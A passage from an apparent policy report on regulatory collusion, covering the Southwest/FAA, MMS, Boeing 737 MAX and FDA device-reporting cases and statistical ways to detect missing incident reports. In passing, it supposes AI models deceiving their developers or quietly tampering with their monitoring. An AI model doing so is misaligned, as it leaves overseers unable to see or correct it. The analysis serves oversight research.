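The Department of Transportation (DOT) Office of Inspector General, which audits the FAA, describes what happened next in its *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines and Use of Regulatory Partnership Programs* (2008). FAA rules required Southwest to ground the 46 affected aircraft and required the supervising inspector to make sure that it did. Instead, the inspector encouraged the airline to file a report under the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, which spares airlines any penalty for violations they report and properly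 fix. The FAA accepted the report on 19 March. Southwest kept flying the aircraft for eight days after it first notified the FAA, carrying an estimated 145,000 passengers on 1,451 flights. When it inspected the aircraft, it found cracks in five.

Southwest stated in its disclosure that it was complying with the order, which meant that it had inspected or grounded every affected aircraft, but it was still flying some that it had not inspected. Two other FAA inspectors and officials at Southwest said the supervising inspector knowingly let the flights continue, and he later admitted allowing them.

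Discretion failed here in two decisions, whether to penalise and whether to investigate. The disclosure programme was a published cooperative policy, and the FAA argued that such programmes reveal problems it might never otherwise hear about. But the programme required a comprehensive solution, and the FAA kept accepting solutions that did not work. Southwest had broken four safety orders eight times since December 2006. The inspector's leniency therefore went beyond what the policy allowed, so the policy cannot explain it.

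Southwest clearly benefited by avoiding a fine and keeping 46 aircraft in service, but the inspector's interest is harder to establish. The DOT Office of Inspector General described an "overly collaborative relationship" but identified no payment or job offer. It found that Southwest's regulatory compliance manager had previously worked at the FAA under the same supervising inspector and had moved to the airline in two weeks. The manager represented Southwest in its dealings with the FAA and managed its compliance with safety orders and its voluntary disclosures.

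The inspector may also have wanted to protect his own office. The FAA had not reviewed Southwest's system for complying with safety orders since 1999, and its inspectors had not completed 21 key inspections for at least five years. Grounding 46 aircraft would have led people to ask why, and in Leaver's model officials try to avoid that sort of criticism. The audit does not attribute this motive to him. A staff shortage could explain the missed inspections, because the FAA was also behind nationally, but not why an inspector who already knew about the aircraft did not ground them.

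The case came out because colleagues objected. One of the two inspectors had raised concerns about Southwest's compliance as early as 2003 and had pressed for a full review since 2006. After one of them took his concerns to the FAA, someone made an anonymous complaint against him. The office's manager said the supervising inspector had indicated that it came from a Southwest representative. The complaint was vague and nobody substantiated it, but the FAA took the whistleblower off his oversight duties for five months while it investigated. FAA managers also moved an inspector who oversaw Northwest Airlines to office work after the airline complained about him. They told him that none of his safety concerns had merit, although some did.

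By April 2007, the FAA's internal reviews had found that the supervising inspector was complicit, but the agency took no enforcement action against Southwest until November. In February 2008, the chairman of the House transportation committee asked the inspector general to investigate. The FAA proposed to fine Southwest more than $10 million, and hearings followed in April. The agency transferred the supervising inspector to another office but never completely relieved him of oversight duties.

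The FAA fully accepted six of the inspector general's eight recommendations. One inspector had previously been able to accept and close a disclosure alone, but both steps now required an office manager's signature. The agency also began work on a rule to bar former inspectors, for two years after leaving, from representing an airline they had inspected. It declined to rotate supervising inspectors, estimating the yearly cost at $12 million for principal inspectors alone and $129.3 million for all flight inspectors. It also declined to set up an independent body to investigate its employees' safety concerns, offering a new internal reporting channel instead. The inspector general called this response "unacceptable".

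Later audits suggest that the weaknesses went beyond one inspector. In 2009, the inspector general found "potential abuse" of a related programme in which airline employees report their own violations, according to AIN's *FAA industry safety program needs work, DOT says* (2009). Another audit, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Has Not Effectively Overseen Southwest Airlines' Systems for Managing Safety Risks* (2020), reached the conclusion stated in its title. Southwest said it had fixed the problems and "adamantly" rejected the criticism of its safety culture, according to Claims Journal's *FAA's Oversight of Southwest Airlines Slammed by Watchdog* (2020). The criticism of the FAA in that account concerns how inspectors assess an airline's own safety system, which suggests poor methods more than complicity.

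An AI regulator that forgives self-reported incidents could repeat the mistake of 2007 if one official can both accept and close a report. The operator would get immunity, and the file would show a prompt disclosure and a closed case.

### Gifts and job talks at the Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, inspected oil and gas platforms in the Gulf of Mexico. Its inspectors recorded the violations they found, which could lead to fines. The agency also gave safety awards to the companies with the fewest violations and penalties in each district, and the winners used the awards in their marketing. A lenient inspector could therefore save a company a fine and help it win customers.

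In October 2008, federal prosecutors in New Orleans received an anonymous letter about gifts to inspectors. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Island Operating Company, et. al* (2010) describes the resulting investigation at the inspectors' office in Lake Charles, Louisiana. Investigators read hundreds of e-mails and interviewed 15 inspectors and supervisors. They found that before 2007 the staff had commonly accepted meals, hunting and fishing trips, and entry to shooting contests from the companies they regulated. Two inspectors had flown to a college football game on a private plane with a manager from an offshore production company.

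One of those two had told an oil company employee in a 2006 e-mail that he accepted gifts from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway". He told investigators that he had never taken a gift in exchange for neglecting his duties. The e-mail is damaging but ambiguous evidence of collusion, because he may have been lenient out of friendship and not in return for the gifts. The district manager said that almost all of the inspectors had worked for oil companies and that some had known people in the industry since childhood.

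Another inspector negotiated for a job at Island Operating Company, which ran platforms for their owners, while he was still inspecting those platforms. Between October 2007 and May 2008, he made 47 inspections of the company's platforms and recorded 16 violations. After the job talks began on 12 June 2008, he made four more inspections and recorded no violations. He joined the company that August.

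The numbers are too small to show much, although the change looks suspicious. If the 16 violations came from 16 different inspections and the platforms were similar, an inspector who had not changed his behaviour would still have had about a 19 percent chance of finding nothing in the next four. If some inspections produced several violations, the chance was higher. The inspector had worked for Island Operating before he joined the agency, so the 16 violations show he was willing to record some against a former employer. How other inspectors would have judged the same platforms is unknown. Interior's ethics rules avoid this difficulty by requiring a written waiver before an employee works on a matter that affects a prospective employer, regardless of the inspection results.

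A confidential source made a more serious allegation, that company staff filled in inspection forms in pencil and inspectors then traced over them in ink. Investigators examined 556 files and found a small number with both pencil and ink, but could not tell whether anyone had altered them fraudulently. A lead inspector said that inspectors often used pencil themselves and routinely signed each other's names. Investigators did not confirm the allegation, and these practices would have made it hard to confirm even if it was true.

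The clearest exchange of interests involved Donald Howard, a regional supervisor in New Orleans. Between August 2004 and July 2006, he accepted a fishing trip, two hunting trips, meals and other gifts worth about $6,678 from Rowan Drilling. After Rowan lost a rig in Hurricane Rita in September 2005, Howard improperly issued a letter directing the company to salvage it, apparently at Rowan's own request. The letter appeared to be integral to Rowan's attempt to collect $90 million in insurance, and the gifts came to less than 0.01% of that amount. In the theory, a company would pay at most what it gains from a favour, but Howard's case suggests that the actual price can be much lower.

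The agency's regional director had reported Howard. The agency fired him in January 2007, and he pleaded guilty to making a false statement by leaving gifts off a disclosure form. The court gave him a year of probation, a $3,000 fine and 100 hours of community service. Prosecutors declined to bring charges over the Lake Charles findings.

Several inspectors said that the gifts stopped or fell sharply after Howard's investigation and dismissal. They had an obvious reason to say so, but if they were right, his case did more to curb gifts than the annual ethics training that everyone in the region received. His case did not stop the job talks, which took place a year and a half later. The covering memo to the 2010 report places all of the misconduct before 2007, but the report's own dates contradict this. Tirole's reasoning about covert favours would also suggest that a job is easier to defend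 than a hunting trip.

The inspector general released the report in May 2010, a month after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, but did not connect the gifts to that accident. By then, the Interior Secretary had announced plans to split the agency into three. The agency promised more ethics training and controls such as a two-year waiting period to limit conflicts of interest. The department also asked the inspector general to check whether violations had continued after new ethics rules in 2009, according to the Department of the Interior's *Salazar* (2010).

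### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused new flight software, MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The FAA had certified the aircraft in March 2017.

The FAA may delegate certification work to a manufacturer's own employees. About 1,500 of these "authorized representatives" worked at Boeing, which paid and supervised them. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers. In 2013, the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. These figures come from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure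 wrote after an 18-month investigation.

Boeing wanted to compete with a new Airbus model, keep to its schedule and spare airlines the cost of simulator training. The FAA wanted to do more with limited staff. Delegating certification work to Boeing served both aims, and it moved much of the regulator's discretion inside the company. At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees discussed presenting MCAS as an addition to an existing system. They noted in the minutes that if they called it a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed with the plan. An AI operator makes a similar decision when it chooses whether an event meets the definition of a reportable incident, but at Boeing the person who was supposed to protect the regulator's interests took part in the decision.

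Boeing disputed this account. Its chief counsel for regulatory affairs wrote to the committee that the participants had agreed to keep using the name MCAS and had then closed the item.

Other information never reached the FAA either. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, a condition he found "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes pilots will respond within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew of the result, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and no rule specifically required them to. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure". Two former managers of the 737 MAX programme told committee staff they knew of the survey but did not consider such pressure a significant issue.

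The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure attributed the FAA's weak oversight to "regulatory capture". Its best evidence is that FAA managers who had the facts overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing over the rudder cables on the 737 MAX and lightning protection on the 787. In an FAA staff survey in 2019 and 2020, 56 percent of respondents in the certification service said that external pressure, such as from industry, got in the way of safety decisions. In the same survey, 71 percent of respondents said that their immediate manager supported safety. Only a quarter of the staff invited to take the wider survey responded, and people with complaints may have been more likely to do so.

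The FAA was also slow to penalise Boeing. In 2015, Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle a series of FAA enforcement cases, and up to $24 million more if it failed to meet the terms. The committee cited a June 2019 *Washington Post* report that Boeing had missed some of its obligations and that the FAA had not imposed the additional penalties.

Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with FAA regulations. The committee replied that if an aircraft that met the rules could crash twice in five months, the rules were flawed. This supports one of the rival explanations, that the law was narrow. Boeing's silence about the simulator result and the small size of the FAA's office support two others. The managers' decisions to overrule their experts can reasonably be described as capture, but the committee did not show that the managers gained anything personally, so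 collusion in the sense of a shared gain remains unproven.

The crashes prompted the investigation, and Boeing's internal records supplied much of the evidence. The committee received an estimated 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others, and whistleblowers provided more. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, and the aircraft was still out of service when the committee reported 18 months later. At a hearing in May 2019, the FAA's acting head had already conceded that MCAS should have been classified as "safety-critical", which would have attracted more scrutiny. The same month, he told foreign aviation authorities that US airlines had suffered one passenger death in ten years and 90 million flights.

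### Device reports that the public could not see

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires medical device makers to report injuries and malfunctions, and it normally publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE. In 1997, it began to let some makers send quarterly summaries of well-known problems instead of individual reports, under a programme called alternative summary reporting. Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, wrote in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* that the agency had granted 108 of these exemptions, and that the summaries left staff more time to look for new and less understood risks.

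The summaries went to the FDA but not into MAUDE, so any failure was in the decision about what to publish. KFF Health News' *FDA To End Program That Hid Millions Of Reports On Faulty Medical Devices* found that, for surgical staplers in 2016, MAUDE contained 84 reports of harm, while the FDA's internal database received almost 10,000 more malfunction reports. A recent FDA commissioner had not known the programme existed. One engineer who advises health systems said he might have searched for problems, found nothing and concluded there were none.

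Both sides benefited, because the FDA had fewer individual reports to process and the makers had less paperwork and less bad publicity. But any sensible cooperative policy benefits both sides, and several facts count against collusion. The FDA set the terms in advance, and makers had to apply for the exemption and still tell the agency what had gone wrong. Brennan (2019) reported in *FDA Releases 20 Years of Data on Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* that the FDA also said it had limited the programme to well-characterised events and excluded some serious ones. None of the accounts describes an official receiving a favour or the FDA letting a company hide reports from the agency itself.

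But the policy was much less open than it should have been. Outsiders could get the summaries only through freedom of information requests, which could take months or years, and they had to know that the summaries existed. From 2017, the FDA required makers to add a public "companion" report with the number of events in each quarter. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the agency then maintained that nearly all the data since 2017 was available in MAUDE. Quarterly totals are a poor substitute for the reports themselves, and the FDA accepted more than 190,000 injury reports under the old programme in the first nine months of 2018.

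On this evidence, alternative summary reporting was a real exemption that the FDA publicised badly, and calling it collusion would go too far. The case for collusion would be stronger if there were signs that the FDA granted exemptions to favoured companies or used them to avoid acting on a danger it recognised. One episode comes close to the latter, though it involved a different exemption for reports connected with lawsuits. In February 2019, the FDA showed an advisory panel 476 adverse events from 2017 for a type of pelvic mesh. It did not mention nearly 12,000 reports that eight mesh makers had filed that year under the lawsuit exemption. The FDA said those reports lacked the detail needed to judge whether they were relevant, and it later ordered makers to stop selling that type of mesh for the use under review.

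Journalists brought the programme to wide attention. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) reported in 2018 on its use by makers of breast implants, and Kaiser Health News (now KFF Health News) revealed in March 2019 that the programme had collected 1.1 million reports since 2016. The FDA formally ended the programme that June, revoked the last 13 exemptions and released more than 6 million reports, according to ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports*. A successor programme still accepts summaries, but only of malfunctions, and the summaries are public.

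California law provides similar confidentiality for AI incidents. Its Office of Emergency Services is not colluding when it obeys that law, but anyone who judges AI safety from the state's public record could be misled as easily as someone who looked up surgical staplers in the FDA's public database in 2016.

### The cases that nobody exposed

Routine supervision exposed hardly any of this. Two cases came to light through people inside or close to the agency, and the others through accidents or the press.

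| Case | What brought it to light | Documented gain on the regulator's side | Main competing explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest Airlines | Two inspectors who objected | None, but close ties to a former subordinate | The inspector's fear of criticism |
| Minerals Management Service, Lake Charles | An anonymous letter | Gifts, meals and, for one inspector, a job | Old friendships |
| Minerals Management Service, Howard | His regional director | Gifts worth about $6,678 | None that fits well |
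| Boeing 737 MAX | Two crashes | Less work for a small office | Concealment, narrow rules, few staff |
| Alternative summary reporting | Journalists | Less work for the agency | A cooperative policy |

Cases like these cannot show how common collusion is. Four exposed offices would imply only four or five colluding offices in total if investigators expose nine in ten, but about forty if they expose one in ten. The reports don't establish what share investigators expose. The DOT Office of Inspector General acknowledged a version of this problem when it wrote that the FAA "cannot have assurance" that the failures were unique to Southwest, though the FAA also could not be sure that they were widespread.

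The cases also provide little evidence about which warning signs to trust, because nobody studied a comparable group of honest offices. Southwest's compliance manager was a former FAA inspector, but other airlines may well have employed former inspectors in similar posts without any trouble. If so, this warning sign would be nearly worthless. The same problem applies to Boeing's minutes from 2013. The committee examined only Boeing's use of delegated authority, so it could not say whether other manufacturers held similar meetings about aircraft that never crashed.

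Some kinds of collusion are also probably more likely to be exposed than others. The Southwest case came to light because colleagues objected strongly enough to risk their duties, and the Lake Charles accuser sent an unsigned letter. When everyone in an office is comfortable with an arrangement, nobody complains. Investigators also depend on people carelessly putting things in writing, as one inspector did in an e-mail about his good friends. Officials who understand each other without writing anything down leave no such evidence. A tacit understanding over AI incident reports would be similarly undocumented, so past scandals may be a poor guide to what it looks like.

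A better estimate would require someone to select files without waiting for a scandal. The search of 556 inspection forms was the most systematic test in any of these investigations, but it failed because the Lake Charles office had never kept its forms in a way that showed who had written them.

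## How can missing or altered incident reports be detected?

Researchers have found missing and altered records without a whistleblower or an incriminating e-mail, by examining whole sets of records for patterns that honest reporting would be unlikely to produce. They have compared official figures with an independent measure, looked for results that cluster just inside a limit, searched test data for signs of a known trick, and checked dates. Most of these methods need hundreds or thousands of records, and AI regulators will probably have far fewer for years.

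### Comparison with an independent measure

A count or reading of events is an independent measure if neither the operator nor its regulator controls it. If it disagrees with the official record and both cover the same events, at least one of them is wrong.

Air pollution reporting in China is the clearest example. Between about 2008 and 2012, cities reported their own "Blue Sky Days" with minimal oversight, according to ABFER's research slides, *Strategic Capture Of Monitors*. The government then built about 1,500 automated monitoring stations across 367 cities. Automation made the readings much harder for local officials to alter, and it started on different days in different cities.

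Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared reported PM10 (particles small enough to inhale) just before and just after each city automated its pollution monitoring, a method called regression discontinuity. Real pollution changes with the weather and traffic, but automating the monitors would not make it jump that day. Across 654 such comparisons, reported PM10 rose by 35 percent immediately and stayed higher. If the automated readings were correct, the earlier ones had shown only about 74 percent of the true level (1/1.35). The result is stronger because cities automated on different dates, which a nationwide dust storm would not have matched.

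People also searched online for face masks and air filters more often after the switch, which suggests that the old figures had misled them.

This method attributes any other change on the same day to manipulation. For example, a new instrument may read higher than the old one in the same air, or stand closer to a busy road. But Greenstone and colleagues found more under-reporting in poorer cities, which a change of instrument would not easily explain. An independent measure may also lose its independence. Research discussed in the ABFER slides found that new collusive ties formed after a monitoring reform, and that under-reporting followed.

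No AI regulator can detect incidents automatically, the way an air monitor detects pollution. In some industries, a regulator can check a report independently by repeating the inspection, as researchers did with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, but an AI incident can't be inspected again once it is over. Someone else, such as a hospital or an insurer, usually has a record when an AI system harms outsiders, but if a model deceives its own developer, the only evidence may be in the developer's logs.

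### Bunching below a threshold

If exceeding a limit has bad consequences, officials may alter results that are slightly over it. The altered results then cluster just below the limit and leave a gap just above it. This pattern is called bunching.

*The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) examines a Chinese programme that began in 2004. The government set "death ceilings" for each province in several categories of accident, and officials whose province exceeded a ceiling risked their promotions. Because accidents depend partly on luck, honestly reported totals should fall just above a ceiling about as often as just below it. Reported deaths instead showed a sharp break at the ceiling in every category, which Fisman and Wang considered suggestive of manipulation.

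Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 provincial totals fall within 5 percent of their ceilings, 60 below and 20 above. If each total were equally likely to fall on either side, the chance of 60 or more falling below would be less than 1 in 100,000.

Bunching can also result from real efforts to prevent deaths. A province near its ceiling might prevent further deaths by closing its most dangerous mines for the rest of the period. General safety improvements would probably lower high totals as well, producing a slope instead of a sharp break, but an emergency closure after the last permitted death could produce a sharp break without any false reporting. Fisman and Wang also found that accidental deaths fell further in provinces that gave safety incentives to municipal officials. If those same officials supplied the death counts, hidden deaths would look the same in the data as prevented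 ones.

A change in the limit makes the evidence stronger, because honest improvement usually takes time. Pierce and Snyder found a sharp drop in vehicle emissions test results at the legal threshold. When the state tightened its standards, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately. Pierce and Snyder concluded that testing stations bending the procedure to help their customers could explain this, but legitimate repairs could not.

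AI incident reports are less suited to this test. California's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion are so high that few incidents will come near them. If four damage estimates did fall close to the $1 billion threshold, three or more would be below it by chance 31 percent of the time. Reports will probably also bunch just before the fifteen-day deadline, but only because people tend to finish work when it is due.

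### Statistical fingerprints in test records

Some kinds of cheating leave a trace that an analyst who knows the method can look for. Oliva (2015), in *Environmental Regulations and Corruption*, looked for such a trace in the emissions tests that cars in Mexico City have to pass. A computer records the exhaust reading directly, so technicians can't enter a false result, but they do enter the car's details. A technician bribed by a driver can therefore test a clean "donor" car a second time and record the reading under the dirty car's registration.

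Two readings from one car are more alike than readings from two different cars. At a centre that uses donor cars, each reading should therefore help predict the next one on the same machine, even if the two cars have little in common on paper. Oliva's 2012 working paper tests this with a regression, which in simplified form is

rₜ = γrₜ₋₁ + βxₜ + error

where rₜ is the reading for a pollutant in one test, rₜ₋₁ is the reading from the test before it on the same machine, and xₜ stands for other things that affect emissions, such as the car's make, age and mileage. If nobody cheats, γ should be zero. Oliva also controlled for readings on neighbouring machines at about the same time, in case similar cars had arrived together.

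The data covered every test of 1.6 million vehicles in 2003. Of the 80 centres, 63 showed evidence of cheating at the 5 percent significance level. If all 80 had been honest, about four would have shown such evidence by chance. The correlation was stronger when tests were less than five minutes apart, as expected if the technician didn't have to swap cars. At the most suspicious centres, a car's age predicted its emissions less well, which makes sense if many of the readings came from other cars.

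Undercover reporting from 2002 also supports the result. Reporters took a dirty car to seven randomly chosen centres, and six sold them a certificate for a tip of $5 to $40. The centres were subject to unannounced inspections and had to have cameras with publicly available video, but neither prevented the cheating.

The test could still flag an honest centre. If a company brought in several badly maintained cars and the staff sent them all to one machine, the readings would be correlated without any bribe. The test could also miss a technician who used his own car as the donor for one customer at a time. It identifies centres but can't show which drivers paid. Oliva estimated how many drivers paid by using the centres with little sign of cheating to predict honest pass rates, then looking for excess passes elsewhere. By this estimate, at least 9.6 percent of owners of older cars had paid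 a bribe, typically about $20. The true share may be higher because owners of dirty cars probably avoided the honest centres, which would have made the predicted honest pass rates too high.

Applying this method to AI would require a form of cheating that leaves traces in the documents a regulator receives. Copying old text is one candidate, since an operator whose quarterly risk summary repeats the last one word for word may not have made a new assessment.

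Copied text is a weak sign of concealment because companies often reuse old text. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared AI incidents with the risk warnings that companies publish for investors in filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In 845 cases, the company's filings warned of that type of risk both before and after the incident. The relevant passage did not change in 378 of these cases, and in another 368 it changed without adding anything about that type of risk. Companies mostly reused the old text even though they can be liable for misstatements in these filings.

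### Delay and missing dates

Checking dates is probably the easiest of these methods, because a regulator already has the records it needs. Medical device makers normally have 30 days to report an injury, death or malfunction to the FDA. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) compared the date each maker said it had learned of an event with the date the FDA received the report. The study covered September 2019 to December 2022. The counts below come from the publisher's summary of the study, BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*.

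| Time from the maker's notice to the FDA's receipt | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Date missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

According to the summary, makers failed to submit more than 1.2 million reports by the deadline, but that figure includes reports without a usable date. About 600,000 reports, or 13.5 percent, were demonstrably late. If every undated report was also late, the share was 29 percent, so the true share is somewhere between the two. HealthDay's *Makers Drag Feet Reporting Medical Device Side Effects* (2025) uses the higher figure when it states that nearly a third were late. Many of the dates may be missing because of carelessness, but a maker that wanted to hide a delay would also have reason to leave the date out.

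Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. An inspector could look at these first, although a company that files many reports will have many late ones even if it is no slower than its competitors. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4 percent of those about high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9 percent for low-risk devices.

The main weakness is that the maker supplies the starting date. A company that learned of an injury in January but writes down June will appear punctual if it reports in June. The method therefore catches only late companies that record the true date. Everhart and colleagues acknowledged that makers may have misreported dates, and they could not determine why reports were late.

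The FDA's database has other gaps that conceal delays. Makers must report within five working days when action is needed to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, but the database does not show which reports this deadline applies to, according to MedTech Dive. A report due in five working days can therefore take 30 days and still count as on time. Makers also often classify deaths as injuries or malfunctions, so the study's count of 1,004 late death reports may be too low. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined 943 FDA reports on devices that use AI and found that important fields were often incomplete.

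California's deadline for reporting AI incidents has the same weakness, because it runs from the date the incident is discovered, and the operator knows best when that was. The regulator could at least refuse any report that leaves the discovery date blank.

### A two-list estimate

Dates reveal only the delays in reports that eventually arrive. To estimate how many never arrive, an analyst can compare the regulator's file with a second list of incidents. Suppose the regulator has received 20 reports, an independent list contains 30 reportable incidents, and 12 incidents appear in both. Operators reported 12 of the 30 incidents on the independent list, or 40 percent. If they reported the same share of all incidents, the 20 reports are 40 percent of the total, which is therefore about 50:

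20 × 30 / 12 = 50

The two lists together contain 38 different incidents (20 + 30 − 12), so about 12 appear in neither.

This assumes that being on one list makes an incident no more or less likely to be on the other. In practice, many lists tend to catch the same events, which makes reporting look better than it is. A fatal accident is likely to reach both the newspapers and the regulator, while a model's quiet tampering with its monitoring may reach neither. Suppose 50 more incidents happened inside the operators' offices, where no journalist could see them, and the operators reported none. The lists would still contain 20 and 30 incidents with 12 in common, so the estimate would still be 50. But the true total would be 100 and the true reporting rate only 20 percent.

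The estimate can also make reporting look worse than it is. If journalists mainly investigate incidents that operators have hidden, the lists will overlap too little. Poor matching has the same effect. An analyst who fails to match two of the 12 shared incidents, perhaps because the descriptions differ, will count ten matches and estimate a total of 60.

### Which lists could serve for AI?

The obvious sources to check incident reports against are the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors compile largely from the news, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Allmendinger and colleagues combined these two with a third public list and identified 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, including 6,129 from the OECD monitor alone.

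Comparing the two lists only with each other would reveal little about unreported incidents, because both depend on news coverage and tend to miss the same ones. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) points out that news coverage favours novel or emotive stories and measurable harm such as a death, and is likely to miss more technical incidents. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) notes that all three lists rely mainly on English-language sources and may record related events separately. Coverage also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that public interest in AI increases the number of recorded incidents, but that journalists may ignore individual failures as AI becomes routine.

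Comparing either list with the regulator's confidential file would be more useful, but the analyst would first have to decide which entries are distinct incidents that meet the legal definition. That decision can change the count substantially. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), Mengesha, Owen and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. A language model found 77 matching entries. Removing duplicates and articles that described a general problem left three individual cases. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), which reviewed more than 750 incidents, concluded that some uncertainty about cause, severity and technical details is unavoidable.

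A news article may also lack the facts needed to apply the definition. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases mostly hold high-level information, while developers can collect much fuller records on their own systems. An article might show that a model lied to its developer, but it probably wouldn't show that the lie met California's test of increased catastrophic risk.

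The share of incidents that companies disclose to investors is also a poor measure of how often they report incidents to regulators. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to the filings of publicly traded companies and found that the companies had disclosed only 33 of them, or 1.7 percent. But these filings have to cover only what matters to investors, so a company could omit an incident from them and still report it properly to a safety regulator. The sample also excluded privately held firms, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among the companies with the most recorded incidents.

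Better second lists would come from people who learn of incidents in some other way. Automated vehicles are the easiest case, since a crash on a public road may also leave a police or insurance record. For incidents inside a company, the second list could be employees' disclosures to California's Attorney General. But employees may be most likely to disclose what their employer has hidden, which would make reporting look worse than it is. In each case, someone with access to the regulator's file would have to match the two lists.

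### When does silence mean something?

A regulator may receive no reports at all from an operator. If incidents happen independently of one another and an honest operator would be expected to file λ reports in a year, the chance that it files none is

P(0) = e^−λ

Under the Poisson formula for rare events, an honest operator expected to file three reports would file none about 5 percent of the time. If only one report was expected, it would file none about 37 percent of the time.

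| Reports expected from an honest operator | Chance of none if it reports everything | Chance of none if it hides half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 61% |
| 3 | 5% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 8% |

A year without reports is little reason to suspect an operator if an honest one would be expected to file only one report a year. Such a year is less than twice as likely for an operator that hides half its incidents as for an honest one. California's definition of a reportable incident is so narrow that the expected number of reports per year from a single operator could easily be below one.

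A regulator with ten operators must also be careful about singling out the one that files the fewest reports. If all ten are honest and each is expected to file three reports, there is still about a 40 percent chance that at least one files none. Pooling reports across operators gives a stronger test. If each of the ten is expected to file half a report, they should file five in total, and the chance that none files any is only 0.7 percent. But incidents may not be independent, because several products can share one faulty model. Incidents may then cluster in some years, which makes years without reports more common than the formula predicts.

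The expected number is hard to estimate. Mengesha and colleagues warn that raw counts depend on how readily people report incidents, how much they use the systems, and how often each use causes harm. They estimated that American conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm tripled from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while harmful ones rose only from 2.4 million to 4 million. An analyst who assumed that harm grows in step with use would have expected 7.2 million harmful conversations, and might have concluded that 3.2 million cases were missing when chatbots had instead become safer. These are rough estimates that apply OpenAI's figures to the whole industry, but any forecast of AI incidents would have to make similar assumptions.

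### Why a missing report does not identify the culprit

In the two-list example, 18 of the 30 incidents on the independent list are missing from the regulator's file. Some may have fallen outside the legal definition, the operator may have concealed others alone, and an official may have helped conceal the rest. The calculated figure of 40 percent does not distinguish between these explanations.

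The studies from other industries have the same limitation. A break in the death counts at a ceiling doesn't show whether provincial officials altered the figures or mine owners hid deaths from them. Manufacturers were responsible for sending device reports on time, but the FDA accepted hundreds of thousands with no usable date, and the dates don't show whether the agency lacked staff or preferred not to object. Oliva came closest to detecting collusion, because using a donor car requires a technician's help, but the test results don't show whether the government inspectors who visited the centres knew about the cheating.

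To find out who was responsible, an investigator would have to trace each of the 18 incidents through the operator's internal records and the regulator's incoming mail. If the operator recorded an incident but no report reached the regulator, that suggests the operator was responsible, unless an official told it not to report. If a report arrived but is missing from the regulator's file, that suggests someone at the agency was responsible, though they may have either hidden the report or lost it.

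## How can leniency by particular regulators be detected?

The operator and the regulator hold the records that could show who is responsible for a missing report, and few outsiders can see them. Another approach is to compare regulators. If two agencies or officials judge the same firm under the same rules and one is consistently more lenient, the firm's own conduct doesn't explain the difference. Researchers have made such comparisons for banks, coal mines, patent applications and securities lawsuits. These comparisons can reveal only relative leniency, so they would miss a firm that every regulator treats with equal leniency.

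### State and federal bank examiners

A simple comparison of two regulators can mislead because firms often choose between them. An American bank picks a state or a national charter, and that choice largely determines who supervises it. If the banks under one regulator have better ratings, the regulator may be lenient, or it may attract healthier banks.

For many state-chartered banks, rules determine whether state or federal examiners conduct each examination. Since the mid-1990s, state examiners have alternated with examiners from the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare how state and federal examiners rated the same bank. The figures here come from their 2013 working paper of the same title, which covers 1996 to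 2010.

Ideally, state and federal regulators would rate the same bank at the same time. Rotating visits between them comes close because the calendar determines who visits next, regardless of the bank's condition. A bank in decline is as likely to be due for a state visit as for a federal one, so over many visits both regulators see banks in about the same health. If federal examiners came only when a bank looked weak, they would find more problems even if they were no stricter.

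Examiners score each bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble). Federal examiners made 62 percent of the downgrades and state examiners made the other 38 percent. State examiners also made 55 percent of the upgrades, which partly reversed the federal downgrades. Federal and state scores differed most on a bank's management, where examiners probably have the most discretion.

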